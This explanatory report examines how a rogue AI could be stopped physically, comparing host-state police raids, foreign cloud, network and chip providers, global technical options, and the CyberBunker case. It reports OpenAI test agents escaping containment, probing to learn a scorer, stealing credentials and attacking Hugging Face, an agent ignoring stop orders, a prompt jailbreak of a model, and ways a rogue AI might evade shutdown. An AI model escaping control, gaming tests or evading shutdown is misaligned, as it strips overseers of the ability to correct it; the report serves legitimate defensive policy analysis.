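# Stopping a rogue AI on the ground: which checks need a functioning host state

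## Why might stopping a rogue AI depend on the country where it operates?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and any government. Research on the danger has concentrated on preventing such a system from arising, and Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that very little of it deals with a system already at large. A rogue AI's computers need a building and electricity, and people to deliver goods and guard the door. All of this is on the territory of some state, whose police, courts, utilities and customs officers can ordinarily enter the building, cut the power, arrest the guard and turn back the delivery. How much stopping a rogue AI depends on them is disputed.

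The emergency as a whole is called loss of control. Gruetzemacher takes his definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Some cases are accidents, such as when many systems interact faster than people can supervise them. Others are adversarial, meaning that a system works against the people trying to stop it, and these include rogue AI. When Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial cases by severity, he uses "rogue AI" narrowly for a capable, power-seeking system already deep inside critical infrastructure, but elsewhere he also uses it for an agent running from a single data centre. In the broader sense given above, a single copy on a few machines is also a rogue AI.

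How hard it is to regain control of a rogue AI depends on the country where it operates as well as on the software. A copy on a few machines may be easy to remove where police carry out court orders, and very hard to remove where they don't. A host state is one whose territory contains the AI's hardware, helpers or facilities. There can be several at once, with servers in one country and paid helpers in another. A functioning state is one whose police, courts, utilities and customs can carry out an order across most of its territory; it need not be rich or democratic. A foreign provider is a cloud, chip, satellite, network or payment company that serves the territory from a base outside it.

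### What has happened so far

No real case has yet required anyone to seize a rogue AI's servers, cut its power or arrest its helpers. The press uses the word "rogue" for much smaller events. Fortune (2026) applied it to an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that kept deleting its owner's emails in bulk after she told it to stop. The owner, Summer Yue, who works on the behaviour of such agents at Meta, had to shut it off herself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the incident led OpenAI to overhaul its emergency procedures.

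*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses to an escaped AI system on a six-rung ladder. The warning signs it reports concern only the first two rungs. Agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

A more recent candidate for a rogue AI incident looks weak. Microsoft 365 failed worldwide on 12 November 2026, and a day later the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the country. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI could be responsible (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). According to preliminary findings in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), Microsoft traced its failure to a software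 defect in its networking servers, and the head of the aviation agency said he had "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though his investigators had yet to establish the root cause. Mullin's own explanation was that fast AI-written changes overwhelm older systems, which would be a maintenance accident, not an AI acting on its own.

Any answer about physical measures relies on cases from crime, sabotage, arms control and state failure, and on hypothetical scenarios. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many of these scenarios assume capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

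### Two views of who would stop it

One view is that the host state hardly matters, because global companies would catch and stop the system first. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, usually in somebody else's data centre, and uses other firms' networks and paid accounts. Each of those firms can refuse service without police involvement. Some of the tools for stopping an agent already exist. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single agent or an entire company's account and block the credentials the agent relies on. The security firm CrowdStrike offers a switch that ends an agent where it runs, prevents a restart and cuts its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

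Both products work only inside the systems of customers who have installed them. Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, chips would not run without valid authorisation, whichever country they were in and whoever controlled the local police. If the mechanism worked and were universal, stopping a rogue AI would depend little on the country where it operates. Axios adds that existing versions would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of those chips.

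The opposing view starts from the point that stopping a rogue AI still requires physical checks, which are acts by people on the spot that deprive the AI of hardware, power, helpers, premises or goods. The claim concerns five of these checks: seizing servers, cutting power, arresting accomplices, inspecting facilities and blocking procurement. An accomplice is anyone who acts physically for an AI because they are paid, deceived or threatened, whether or not they know they are working for an AI.

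Colgan and colleagues offer considerable support for this view, although they write only about the United States. In their sequence of shutdown options, the developer's own shutdown fails once copies are running on infrastructure the developer does not control. Next come the data centre operator, the network firms that connect the data centre, and finally the utility, the grid operator and the government. They also point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could house a rogue system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Yet the paper's main finding is that even American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, which should worry anyone who trusts in state authority alone.

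People who have rehearsed a rogue AI crisis did not believe that either companies or their own government could manage it alone. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities. A week into it, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They judged that shutting down the affected machines would require help from the firms that make and run them, some of them foreign, and that containing the agents would require rapid cooperation with China. Some thought the shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines. The players also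 said that the United States had no plan ready for such a response. Two hours of role-play can only show what experienced people believe they would need.

Much of the disagreement depends on who owns the hardware the AI is using. The first view is hard to dispute while the AI runs on rented, monitored machines, because the owner can end the rental. That option is gone once the AI runs in its own premises on machines bought through a front company.

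The host state also matters less when a rogue AI is very easy or very hard to contain. A developer that can still switch the system off doesn't need the local police. If copies have spread to computers everywhere, raiding any one building won't be enough, and remote methods are little better. Vermeer, writing for RAND in November 2025, concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that one country acting alone at short notice would probably fall short. The dispute is about the cases in between. Colgan and colleagues argue for a power cut in such a case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that somebody can identify.

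### What an uncontrolled AI needs

Physical checks can work only if the AI has physical needs. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, would operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. He argues that an advanced AI would need all five to function on a global scale, but that some of them alone could keep it going locally or regionally. The table compares the five physical checks with his list and adds a need he leaves out.

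| What the AI needs | Matching physical check |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Seizing servers; inspecting the site to learn what runs there |
| Networks | None of the five |
| Autonomous robots | Blocking procurement of machines and parts |
| Production | Inspecting workshops, factories and laboratories; blocking procurement of materials |
| Power | Cutting the supply |
| Human helpers (absent from Gruetzemacher's list) | Arresting accomplices |

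Cutting off a rogue AI's communications depends less on the host state than cutting off anything else it needs, because network connections cross borders and companies outside the country can often close them.

The absence of human helpers from Gruetzemacher's list favours the second. He discusses people, but as targets an AI might persuade or manipulate, and his list has robots doing work that employees would do today. An AI without a large robot workforce needs people to sign the lease, unload the crates and replace failed disks. Unlike everything else in the table, those people can be questioned, frightened or locked up.

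When Gruetzemacher writes of shutting down power, he means whole grids, a last resort that could harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. Cutting power to one building is far less drastic, and he puts measures confined to a single facility in the mildest of his three classes. The middle class of measures, which covers shutting down computing clusters and networks, rests on the assumption that the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities "can access and control". He says that planners must verify this, because a sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices. Authorities may also lack access because the infrastructure is in a country where their orders have no force.

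### Four questions for an outsider

A substitute is an outside action that achieves the same result as a physical check without the host state's authority. To tell a real substitute from a partial one, it helps to put the same four questions to each check:

1. Can an outsider find the target?
2. Can the outsider reach it, physically or through a connection?
3. Can the outsider act on it with lawful or effective force?
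4. Can the outsider keep the result in place?

Finding the rogue AI comes first because every later step depends on it. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that identifying the right agent in time is harder than stopping it. Sienicki and Sienicki arrive at similar requirements from the theory of accidents. They argue that an off switch works well for a model on known infrastructure, but that beyond this, control depends on whether people can observe the dangerous activity, locate its source, isolate the parts and have the authority to do so. They add that how disruptive it would be to stop a system depends on how far important services rely on it and whether independent fallbacks exist. Neither consideration matters much when the hardware serves only the AI.

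The third question uses the phrase "lawful or effective" because a stop can be one without being the other. A court may order the seizure of servers in another country but have nobody there to carry out the order. Soldiers sent across the border might succeed without any legal right to be there. On a larger scale, Gruetzemacher writes that no single nation could manage a deeply entrenched incident without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. *The Law of Stop* (2026) states the need for cooperation as a general rule that distributed control requires coordination whenever no party can secure an effective halt alone.

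Outsiders may find the last question the hardest. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts an AI's activity, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and warns that lifting containment before neutralisation is complete recreates the original problem. For example, a disconnected server with its disks intact is contained, but it becomes dangerous again when somebody reconnects it.

### One warehouse, worked through

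Suppose a rogue AI has rented a warehouse outside a port city through a company that exists only on paper. The building holds forty second-hand servers with a complete copy of the AI, and a diesel generator for power cuts. Two guards, hired by phone, believe they are protecting an animation studio. A lorry is bringing sixty drones from the harbour. This invented example deliberately includes nothing that would require a superintelligence.

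Outsiders could well find the place, but each would probably have only part of the evidence. A satellite internet company might notice odd traffic from one terminal, a payment firm might see a company with no customers paying two regular wages, and the drone manufacturer has a delivery address. None of them can see the servers. The firms would have to compare records to connect the evidence, and somebody would have to look inside the building to learn what it contains.

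Companies abroad can cut off only some of what the AI relies on. The satellite company can cut the connection, the payment firm can block the wages, and the manufacturer can disable the drones if they need its online activation. No cloud company can shut down the second-hand servers, because none owns or hosts them. Nobody abroad can stop the generator, which runs on fuel from a local dealer.

Within that reach, outsiders can act quickly, and their contracts clearly allow it. Cutting the connection would achieve a lot, since the AI could no longer send instructions from the warehouse or receive news there, but the servers would keep running. Freezing the wages would give the guards a reason to leave, but it would not bring them before an investigator who could ask who had hired them. A foreign government could destroy the building from the air, but that would be an attack on another country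 and might kill two men who thought they worked for animators. It would also burn the evidence of where other copies might be.

The outside effort looks weakest at keeping the AI cut off. A new terminal under another name can restore the connection, and cash can replace the helpers' frozen wages. Drones that have already passed the harbour can go to a different shed. Each company would have to notice the change and respond again for as long as the hardware and helpers remained available.

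A functioning host state can do all this with ordinary officials. The police get the tenant's name from the landlord and a warrant from a judge. An electrician disconnects the generator as well as the mains. Customs officers hold the lorry, the guards give statements, and the police store the servers as evidence. None of these people has to understand AI, but somebody must tell them which warehouse to visit, and the tip may well come from one of the foreign companies. A second copy in another country would survive the raid, and the four questions would have to be answered again there. If the state around the first warehouse had collapsed and its police were no longer paid, no officer would come even if the companies passed on the same address.

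## What can foreign cloud, chip and network companies do from a distance?

Foreign companies might be able to cut a rogue AI off from the services it needs without anyone entering the country where it runs, because so few companies provide those services. A handful of firms design the most advanced chips, another handful rent them out, and a few more run the satellites, backbone networks and payment systems. An AI that acts on a large scale needs most of these services at once, and each firm can withdraw its own without asking the others. A satellite operator, for example, can switch off a terminal in minutes, even if the state where the terminal is located has collapsed.

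On this view, a cut-off can be useful even if the AI recovers from it, because the AI loses money, time and a false identity, and each replacement leaves records with another company. State authority still matters, but it belongs to the foreign country where the provider is based, which can order the provider to act or forbid it from acting.

### Accounts, connections and money

Suspending a cloud account is the remote measure closest to a police raid. A cloud customer rents time on machines in the provider's possession, and the provider's software starts and stops the customer's programs. The provider can therefore halt those programs, cancel the passwords and keys, and keep the disks for investigators. This achieves most of what seizing the servers would, provided that somebody has identified which account to suspend.

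Developers have a similar power over their models. Most people use an advanced model by sending requests to servers that the developer controls, and the developer can stop answering. Every agent that relies on the hosted model then stops working, whichever country it is in. An agent with its own copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, keeps running.

A satellite terminal has to identify itself to the network before it gets a connection, so the operator can refuse it by account or location, as SpaceX did with Starlink terminals at scam compounds in Myanmar. Operators of ground networks can discard traffic to and from chosen addresses. Operators of the larger networks that link a data centre to the rest of the world can also stop carrying all of its traffic. The computers keep running, as in the warehouse example, and a relay through an unblocked address may restore the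 connection.

Banks and card companies can close accounts and refuse transfers. Some cryptocurrency can also be frozen. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the largest stablecoins, can block an address from moving the tokens it holds, whatever country the holder is in. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it in this way.

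Companies regularly use all these powers against fraudsters and sanctioned customers, but they cannot use them to switch off a computer that the AI's helpers own.

### Chips that report their location or switch themselves off

Chip makers could in principle close that gap, but most of what they would need has only been proposed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by technical readiness. It rates both location tracking built into the chip and hardware features that restrict what a chip can do as "low", which means that there are no working prototypes and important aspects remain undefined. Periodic inspections of data centres and controls installed there, such as kill switches for the chips, get the top grade.

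This result is a problem for outsiders, because inspections and on-site controls require someone to be there, with the owner's consent or a state's backing. The measures that would make local access unnecessary were immature, except for tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. That tracking is technically ready and works from abroad, but a delivery record shows only where a chip went first and may be useless after two resales.

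The grades date from July 2025, but the Center for a New American Security's plan for universal chip authorisation was still a proposal in 2026.

Location checks usually rely on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look nearer. A circle with a 500-kilometre radius may cover several countries and is too large to identify a single warehouse, so the method is better suited to detecting smuggling than to directing a raid.

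There are two ways to disable a chip remotely. One is to send it a command to stop, which does nothing if the chip is offline or if the rogue AI controls everything that reaches it. The other is to give the chip a permit that expires, so that it stops unless a new permit arrives. Of the remote powers discussed here, only the expiring permit would work on a disconnected machine. This makes it the most serious long-term alternative to a police raid, if engineers can make it resistant to tampering.

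Older chips would still lack the feature. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had the feature from the start of such a period, about a tenth of the computing power at the end would still lack it. That would help greatly against an AI that needs a large share of the world's chips, but very little against one that needs forty second-hand servers. Barnett and colleagues also gave a low grade to monitoring consumer hardware, which they hoped to exempt unless dangerous models had already spread or needed very little computing power.

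### Fable 5: a government acts through a provider

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast a provider can act under orders from its home state. Anthropic, an American AI developer, released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms. Two days after the public release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with senior officials. According to Nolan (2026), Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get the model to reveal restricted information about cyberattacks.

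Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials first tried persuasion, talking to Anthropic for hours early on Friday 12 June without success. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

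The order was an export-control directive from the Commerce Department, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. *The Law of Stop* explains that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In less than five hours, a model that Anthropic described as having hundreds of millions of users was unavailable in every country, without the involvement of any foreign court or police force.

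This is good evidence that remote action works against a hosted model. A rogue AI that had been renting Fable to do its thinking would have lost access to it by that evening. But the weights were on machines that Anthropic controlled, the models did not resist, and the company obeyed an order it considered a mistake. None of these conditions would hold for an AI running on a stolen copy. The order also worked because Anthropic is American. Washington could not have expected a Chinese provider to comply with the same letter that evening.

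The government acted so fast that it was hard to check whether the order was justified. Anthropic objected that officials had shown it only a narrow way around the safeguards, which turned up minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published the directive, and according to *The Law of Stop* it has never stated the legal basis. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method that had caused the alarm, then restored access in stages, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce. After cutting off hundreds of millions of users on disputed evidence, a government may find its next order harder to justify, even if that order targets a real rogue AI.

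### Hugging Face: a company stops an attacker it cannot identify

Hugging Face needed no government order to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off and the agents supposedly sealed off from the internet. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test because they had inferred that its platform might hold the solutions, according to the company's summary in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. A later independent investigation, cited in *The Law of Stop*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the automated scorer worked.

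According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The agents took 17,613 recorded actions over the whole campaign. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate serious signals from routine noise, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, but it acted without waiting for the police or knowing whose agents they were.

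Hugging Face, a private company, expelled a large group of capable AI agents in about two and a half days with no help from a state. It could do this because it was acting on its own machines. It could remove the agents from its systems, but it could not stop them where they were running.

The agents were running at OpenAI and kept going after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records that on 19 July, six days later, agents in its test environment were still gaining control over more of OpenAI's own systems. An alert that day led to an investigation, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that an OpenAI address appeared in its records too. OpenAI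 then stopped the tests. By 23 July it had reported all work with that family of models shut down, but it found one more copy in use and shut that down on 29 July.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified its models as the source five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. That is quick for tracing a cyberattack, and it depended on OpenAI cooperating and searching its own records. Former officials in the RAND exercises on a rogue AI crisis also faced the problem of attribution, which Smith and colleagues list among the key needs that emerged. If the agents had been running in a warehouse rented by a front company, the victim's records might at best have led to an address where nobody would have been willing to switch them off.

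OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June its monitoring flagged agents probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had taken over an internal software server, the company shut the server down, cancelled the agents' credentials and added new restrictions. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had found another way to the internet. OpenAI had to stop the same activity more than once even though it owned the weights and controlled the whole test environment, so an outside company that can withdraw only one service should expect to do worse.

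Suspending accounts would also have shut out legitimate customers while barely hindering the agents. The agents stored files and stolen credentials in an account belonging to another company's customer, and they routed some of the attack through an application that somebody else had put on Modal, a cloud platform. Hugging Face saw activity spread over many short-lived computing environments, with the control points moving between public services.

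During the clean-up, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the requests because the material looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, where no provider could refuse the work. Refusing service would be equally ineffective against a rogue AI that had its own weights and machines.

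### Acting on the whole world at once

If an AI has spread too widely for any one company to stop, a government might try to disable the infrastructure it depends on everywhere. Vermeer (2025) examined three ways to do this in a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, worldwide and at short notice, against an AI that threatened catastrophe.

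The most violent is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead explodes in space, and the pulse induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At the usual benchmark of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which may be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may well be built in a way that shields their contents. Strong fields also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Land covers about 150 million square kilometres of the Earth, so reaching a tenth of it would take

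15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses in between for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike. The pulse would probably do more certain damage to power grids than to the AI's computers, and people need those grids to fight back. Vermeer remarks that where the targets are known, authorities might simply cut power to a data centre cluster or a region.

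One way to shut down the internet would be for all the large backbone networks to withdraw the routes to internet addresses that they announce to one another, which would make most of the internet unreachable. Washington would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and many are foreign. Disabling the system that translates names into numerical addresses looks easier, because only twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI can use the numbers directly. Since names exist for people's convenience, this measure might hurt the defenders more than the AI.

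Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. Disabling the ten or twenty busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic links and private networks would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

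Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would try to find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. The hunter/killer AI would need enough independence to beat a capable opponent, but more independence raises the risk that its makers lose control of it too. Its advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines.

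Vermeer's pessimism applies to these options, not to all physical measures. He deliberately left out non-technical measures and local technical steps, including cutting power to data centres and isolating parts of a network, and he calls the excluded strategies likely critical elements of an overall response. He also argues that governments that had planned together could rely on rapid local, regional and national action instead of one drastic global act. His study is therefore better evidence that outsiders need host states than that they can do without them.

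### Machines, people and goods already in place

From a distance, foreign companies can cut off ongoing arrangements, such as a subscription, a connection or next month's payment, but they have little power over anything the AI's helpers already have, such as the second-hand servers in the warehouse. Once those servers are offline, they can't receive commands, so no company abroad will be able to stop them until chips with expiring permits are common.

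A rogue AI loses a lot when it goes offline, because it can no longer hire strangers, move money or direct copies of itself in other places. But it can still run, plan and give instructions to people in the same building, and one of them can carry data in and out on a disk. The remaining danger depends on what else is in the building. An AI whose purpose was to break into foreign computers would be close to harmless there, while one with a workshop or laboratory on the premises might not need a connection for weeks.

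The people helping the AI are also hard to influence from a distance. A payment freeze may drive off hired guards, but it has little effect on helpers who act under threat or believe they are working for a good cause.

After goods are delivered, outsiders can still refuse to supply updates, spare parts and replacements. The site then stops working once enough disks have failed and its stocks have run down. That could take months or years, so it helps only if the AI needs longer than that to do serious harm.

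## Who can enter a building and take the servers?

Foreign companies can't stop an offline server that the AI's helpers own, but seizing it is ordinary police work in most countries. Outsiders can do much of the detective work beforehand. They can do little to help with entering the building or keeping the machines locked up in the years afterwards.

| Step | Who does it on the ground | What outsiders can do |
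|---|---|---|
| Tracing activity to an address | Investigators, with records from network, payment and property firms | Much of it, where firms in their own country hold the records |
| Obtaining a warrant | A prosecutor applies and a local judge decides | Supply evidence |
| Forcing entry | Police, sometimes a special unit | Nothing short of a military or secret operation |
| Isolating the machines | Forensic technicians | Cut the outside connection |
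| Preserving evidence | Forensic technicians | Copy what the AI keeps with foreign providers |
| Custody | The police or court evidence store | Nothing |
| Legal challenge | Owners, prosecutors and courts | Supply witnesses and documents |

### The raid on CyberBunker

German police went through all seven steps against CyberBunker, a data centre in a former NATO bunker at Traben-Trarbach on the Moselle. Its Dutch owner, Herman-Johan Xennt, sold "bulletproof hosting": he rented out servers and promised to keep customers online whatever the authorities demanded. He advertised a "stay online policy, no matter what!", according to the judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2023).

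Tracing a server usually starts from its internet address. A public register lists the company that holds the address, and the police ask that company which customer and building it serves. CyberBunker had registered most of its addresses to a Dutch letterbox company, so enquiries ended there. Its website also suggested that the machines were still in the Netherlands, where Xennt had run an earlier bunker. According to Data Center Dynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center in former NATO bunker*, it was the history of the business that caught the attention of a senior German prosecutor, Jörg Angerer.

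To issue a warrant, a judge needs grounds to believe that the building holds evidence of a crime. A cybercrime unit had joined the CyberBunker case by 2015, and later that year it tapped the cable into the bunker and found illegal web pages in the unencrypted traffic. Investigators also built a website that looked like a crooked lottery and tried to get CyberBunker to host it, to prove that the company knowingly helped criminals. Police raided the bunker on 26 September 2019, about four years after the tap.

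Four years would be far too long against a rogue AI. Police who only want to remove a machine would have less to do, since they don't have to prove what the people hosting it knew. But they would still need a legal ground for taking it, and even a working state may not have one if the program has not yet done anything recognisable as a crime.

More than 600 officers took part in the raid, including GSG 9, the German federal police's special unit, according to DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019). They had to get past a fence, cameras and iron doors, then search five underground floors with over 300 rooms. They met no resistance inside because they had picked a time when the whole staff was out at a dinner celebrating an employee's inheritance. Police made the seven arrests at a local restaurant and in a town outside Frankfurt, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Police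 raid NATO bunker data center used illegal activities*.

The timing also protected the evidence. Xennt had once destroyed a server's hard disk after he learned from an official enquiry that it hosted a drug market.

A rogue AI would not go out to dinner. It would be running on the machines when the gate gave way, and it might erase them or send a copy of itself elsewhere. A full copy takes time to send. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. On a line that carries 1 billion bits per second, the transfer takes

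8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about two and a quarter hours. On a line ten times as fast it takes 13 minutes. The police can close off that chance if the network company cuts the line just before they go in.

Once inside, technicians first disconnect every network cable and wireless link. They then decide whether to cut the power. Doing so stops a program immediately but also erases the working memory, which may hold the only keys to the encrypted disks. In a fraud case, investigators may leave the machine on while they copy its memory. A rogue AI would keep running while they did this, possibly with doors, drones or laboratory equipment under its control, so the police might have to cut the power and lose the evidence.

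To preserve what is left, technicians copy each disk bit by bit and calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. If a disk holds the AI, copying it creates another copy of the AI. The evidence store and the office of any defence expert who receives a copy then need guarding as carefully as the original site.

The police at Traben-Trarbach took 403 servers, 412 hard drives, 65 USB sticks, 61 computers and 57 phones. In a raid on a rogue AI, the small items would matter as much as the servers, because a guard could carry out a terabyte of data in a coat pocket.

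### Keeping what the police took

The regional court in Trier convicted all eight defendants in December 2021 of belonging to a criminal organisation. It sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months in prison, and the other sentences ranged from a one-year suspended sentence to four years and three months. The court acquitted them of aiding about 250,000 crimes committed through the sites they hosted (Euronews, *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker*, 2021). The Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittals because the defendants had not known what particular customers were doing at the time.

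The dispute over the hardware lasted longer. The regional court had refused to confiscate a long list of computers and components because it found the list too vague and could not connect the items to particular crimes or establish who owned them. The BGH rejected all three reasons on appeal. It held that all the data centre's equipment had served the criminal organisation and that unclear ownership did not rule out confiscation on security grounds. In September 2023, almost four years after the raid, it sent the question back to a different chamber of the regional court.

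A rogue AI that had bought its servers through a front company would create the same confusion about ownership. If a court orders the police to return a server whose disks still hold the AI, the seizure will only have interrupted it. German law had an answer, but applying it required a court with the authority to rule and an evidence store that still had staff years later.

### When the host state leaves the machines running

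Before the raid, private organisations that track online crime constantly sent complaints to CyberBunker. The staff left about 80 percent of them unread and answered few of the rest truthfully. They rarely switched off a server after repeated complaints, and only because the bunker's internet provider might otherwise have blocked some of its addresses or the whole site. The threat of blocking therefore had some effect, but CyberBunker could avoid it by dropping one customer and keeping the others.

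If the host state doesn't send its police, outsiders have to rely on pressure such as sanctions. In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land, a hosting company based in Russia, according to Reuters' *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025). The three governments accuse it of renting servers to ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand money to release them. The sanctions also covered three of its leaders and three sister companies.

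The three governments evidently knew who the men were. The Australian Federal Police (2025) named two of them, gave the online alias of one, and said that their companies had served cybercriminals for ten years. Sanctions can freeze such people's assets abroad and ban firms in the sanctioning countries from trading with them. That makes it harder for them to buy equipment and collect payments, but it does not physically remove any servers.

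A sanctioned company can also change its name. AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that, in the same announcement, the US Treasury listed Hypercore, which it described as a front for Aeza Group, an internet provider the US had sanctioned earlier that year. If the Treasury is right, the first round of sanctions had left Aeza able to operate behind a new company. A new name would not have helped CyberBunker recover the 403 servers that German police held.

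This suggests that whatever the Russian authorities did over ten years failed to put Media Land out of business, but it doesn't prove that the state protects the company. The comparison with a rogue AI is also limited, because a government may tolerate a host whose victims are all foreign but has more to fear from an AI that could harm its own country. The government might still leave the servers alone if it found the AI useful or did not believe the warning.

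### Asking another state for help

Police who locate a server abroad can ask the state there to seize it. The formal route is mutual legal assistance, which states promise one another in treaties. A prosecutor writes a request that sets out the facts of the case and the measures wanted. A central authority, usually in the justice ministry, sends it to its counterpart in the other country. Lawyers there check the request against the treaty and their own law, which often requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A local prosecutor then applies for a warrant, and local police carry out the search. Foreign officers may observe, but they have no powers of their own.

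A formal request to another country for legal help often takes months. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty from 2001, has a faster process for data that might disappear. Every member keeps a contact point open day and night, and one member can ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days while the full request follows. Preservation saves a record for later use, but it doesn't stop a program from running.

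A request can also warn the target. CyberBunker's staff answered police enquiries late or not at all, and one falsely replied that the data was already gone because the customer had stopped paying. An official who passes a request to the wrong person may give a rogue AI days to move.

If a functioning state refuses a request, diplomats can still bargain with it, and it may change its answer quickly if the danger becomes obvious. In a collapsed state there may be nobody to persuade. The ministry that should handle the request may have no staff, and a judge who signs a warrant may have no police to carry it out. Sometimes a recognised government survives in one district of the capital, or in exile, and can still give formal consent to a foreign operation. That consent settles part of the legal problem, but somebody still has to reach the building and get in. An armed group that controls the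 area might be able to do that, but it has no standing under the treaty system to receive a request.

### Copies in other places

A raid does not affect copies elsewhere, and a rogue AI may have put them in a dozen countries before the first raid. Human criminals already spread their operations this way. The operators of Fraudsters, a forum for illegal goods that CyberBunker hosted for a time, regularly changed hosting companies to hide their tracks, sometimes every day. The people who run the hosting companies move too. Xennt left the Netherlands for Germany after firefighters found an ecstasy laboratory in his first bunker, and Krebs on Security (2019) notes that at least two of the accused had already been through the closure of an earlier bunker.

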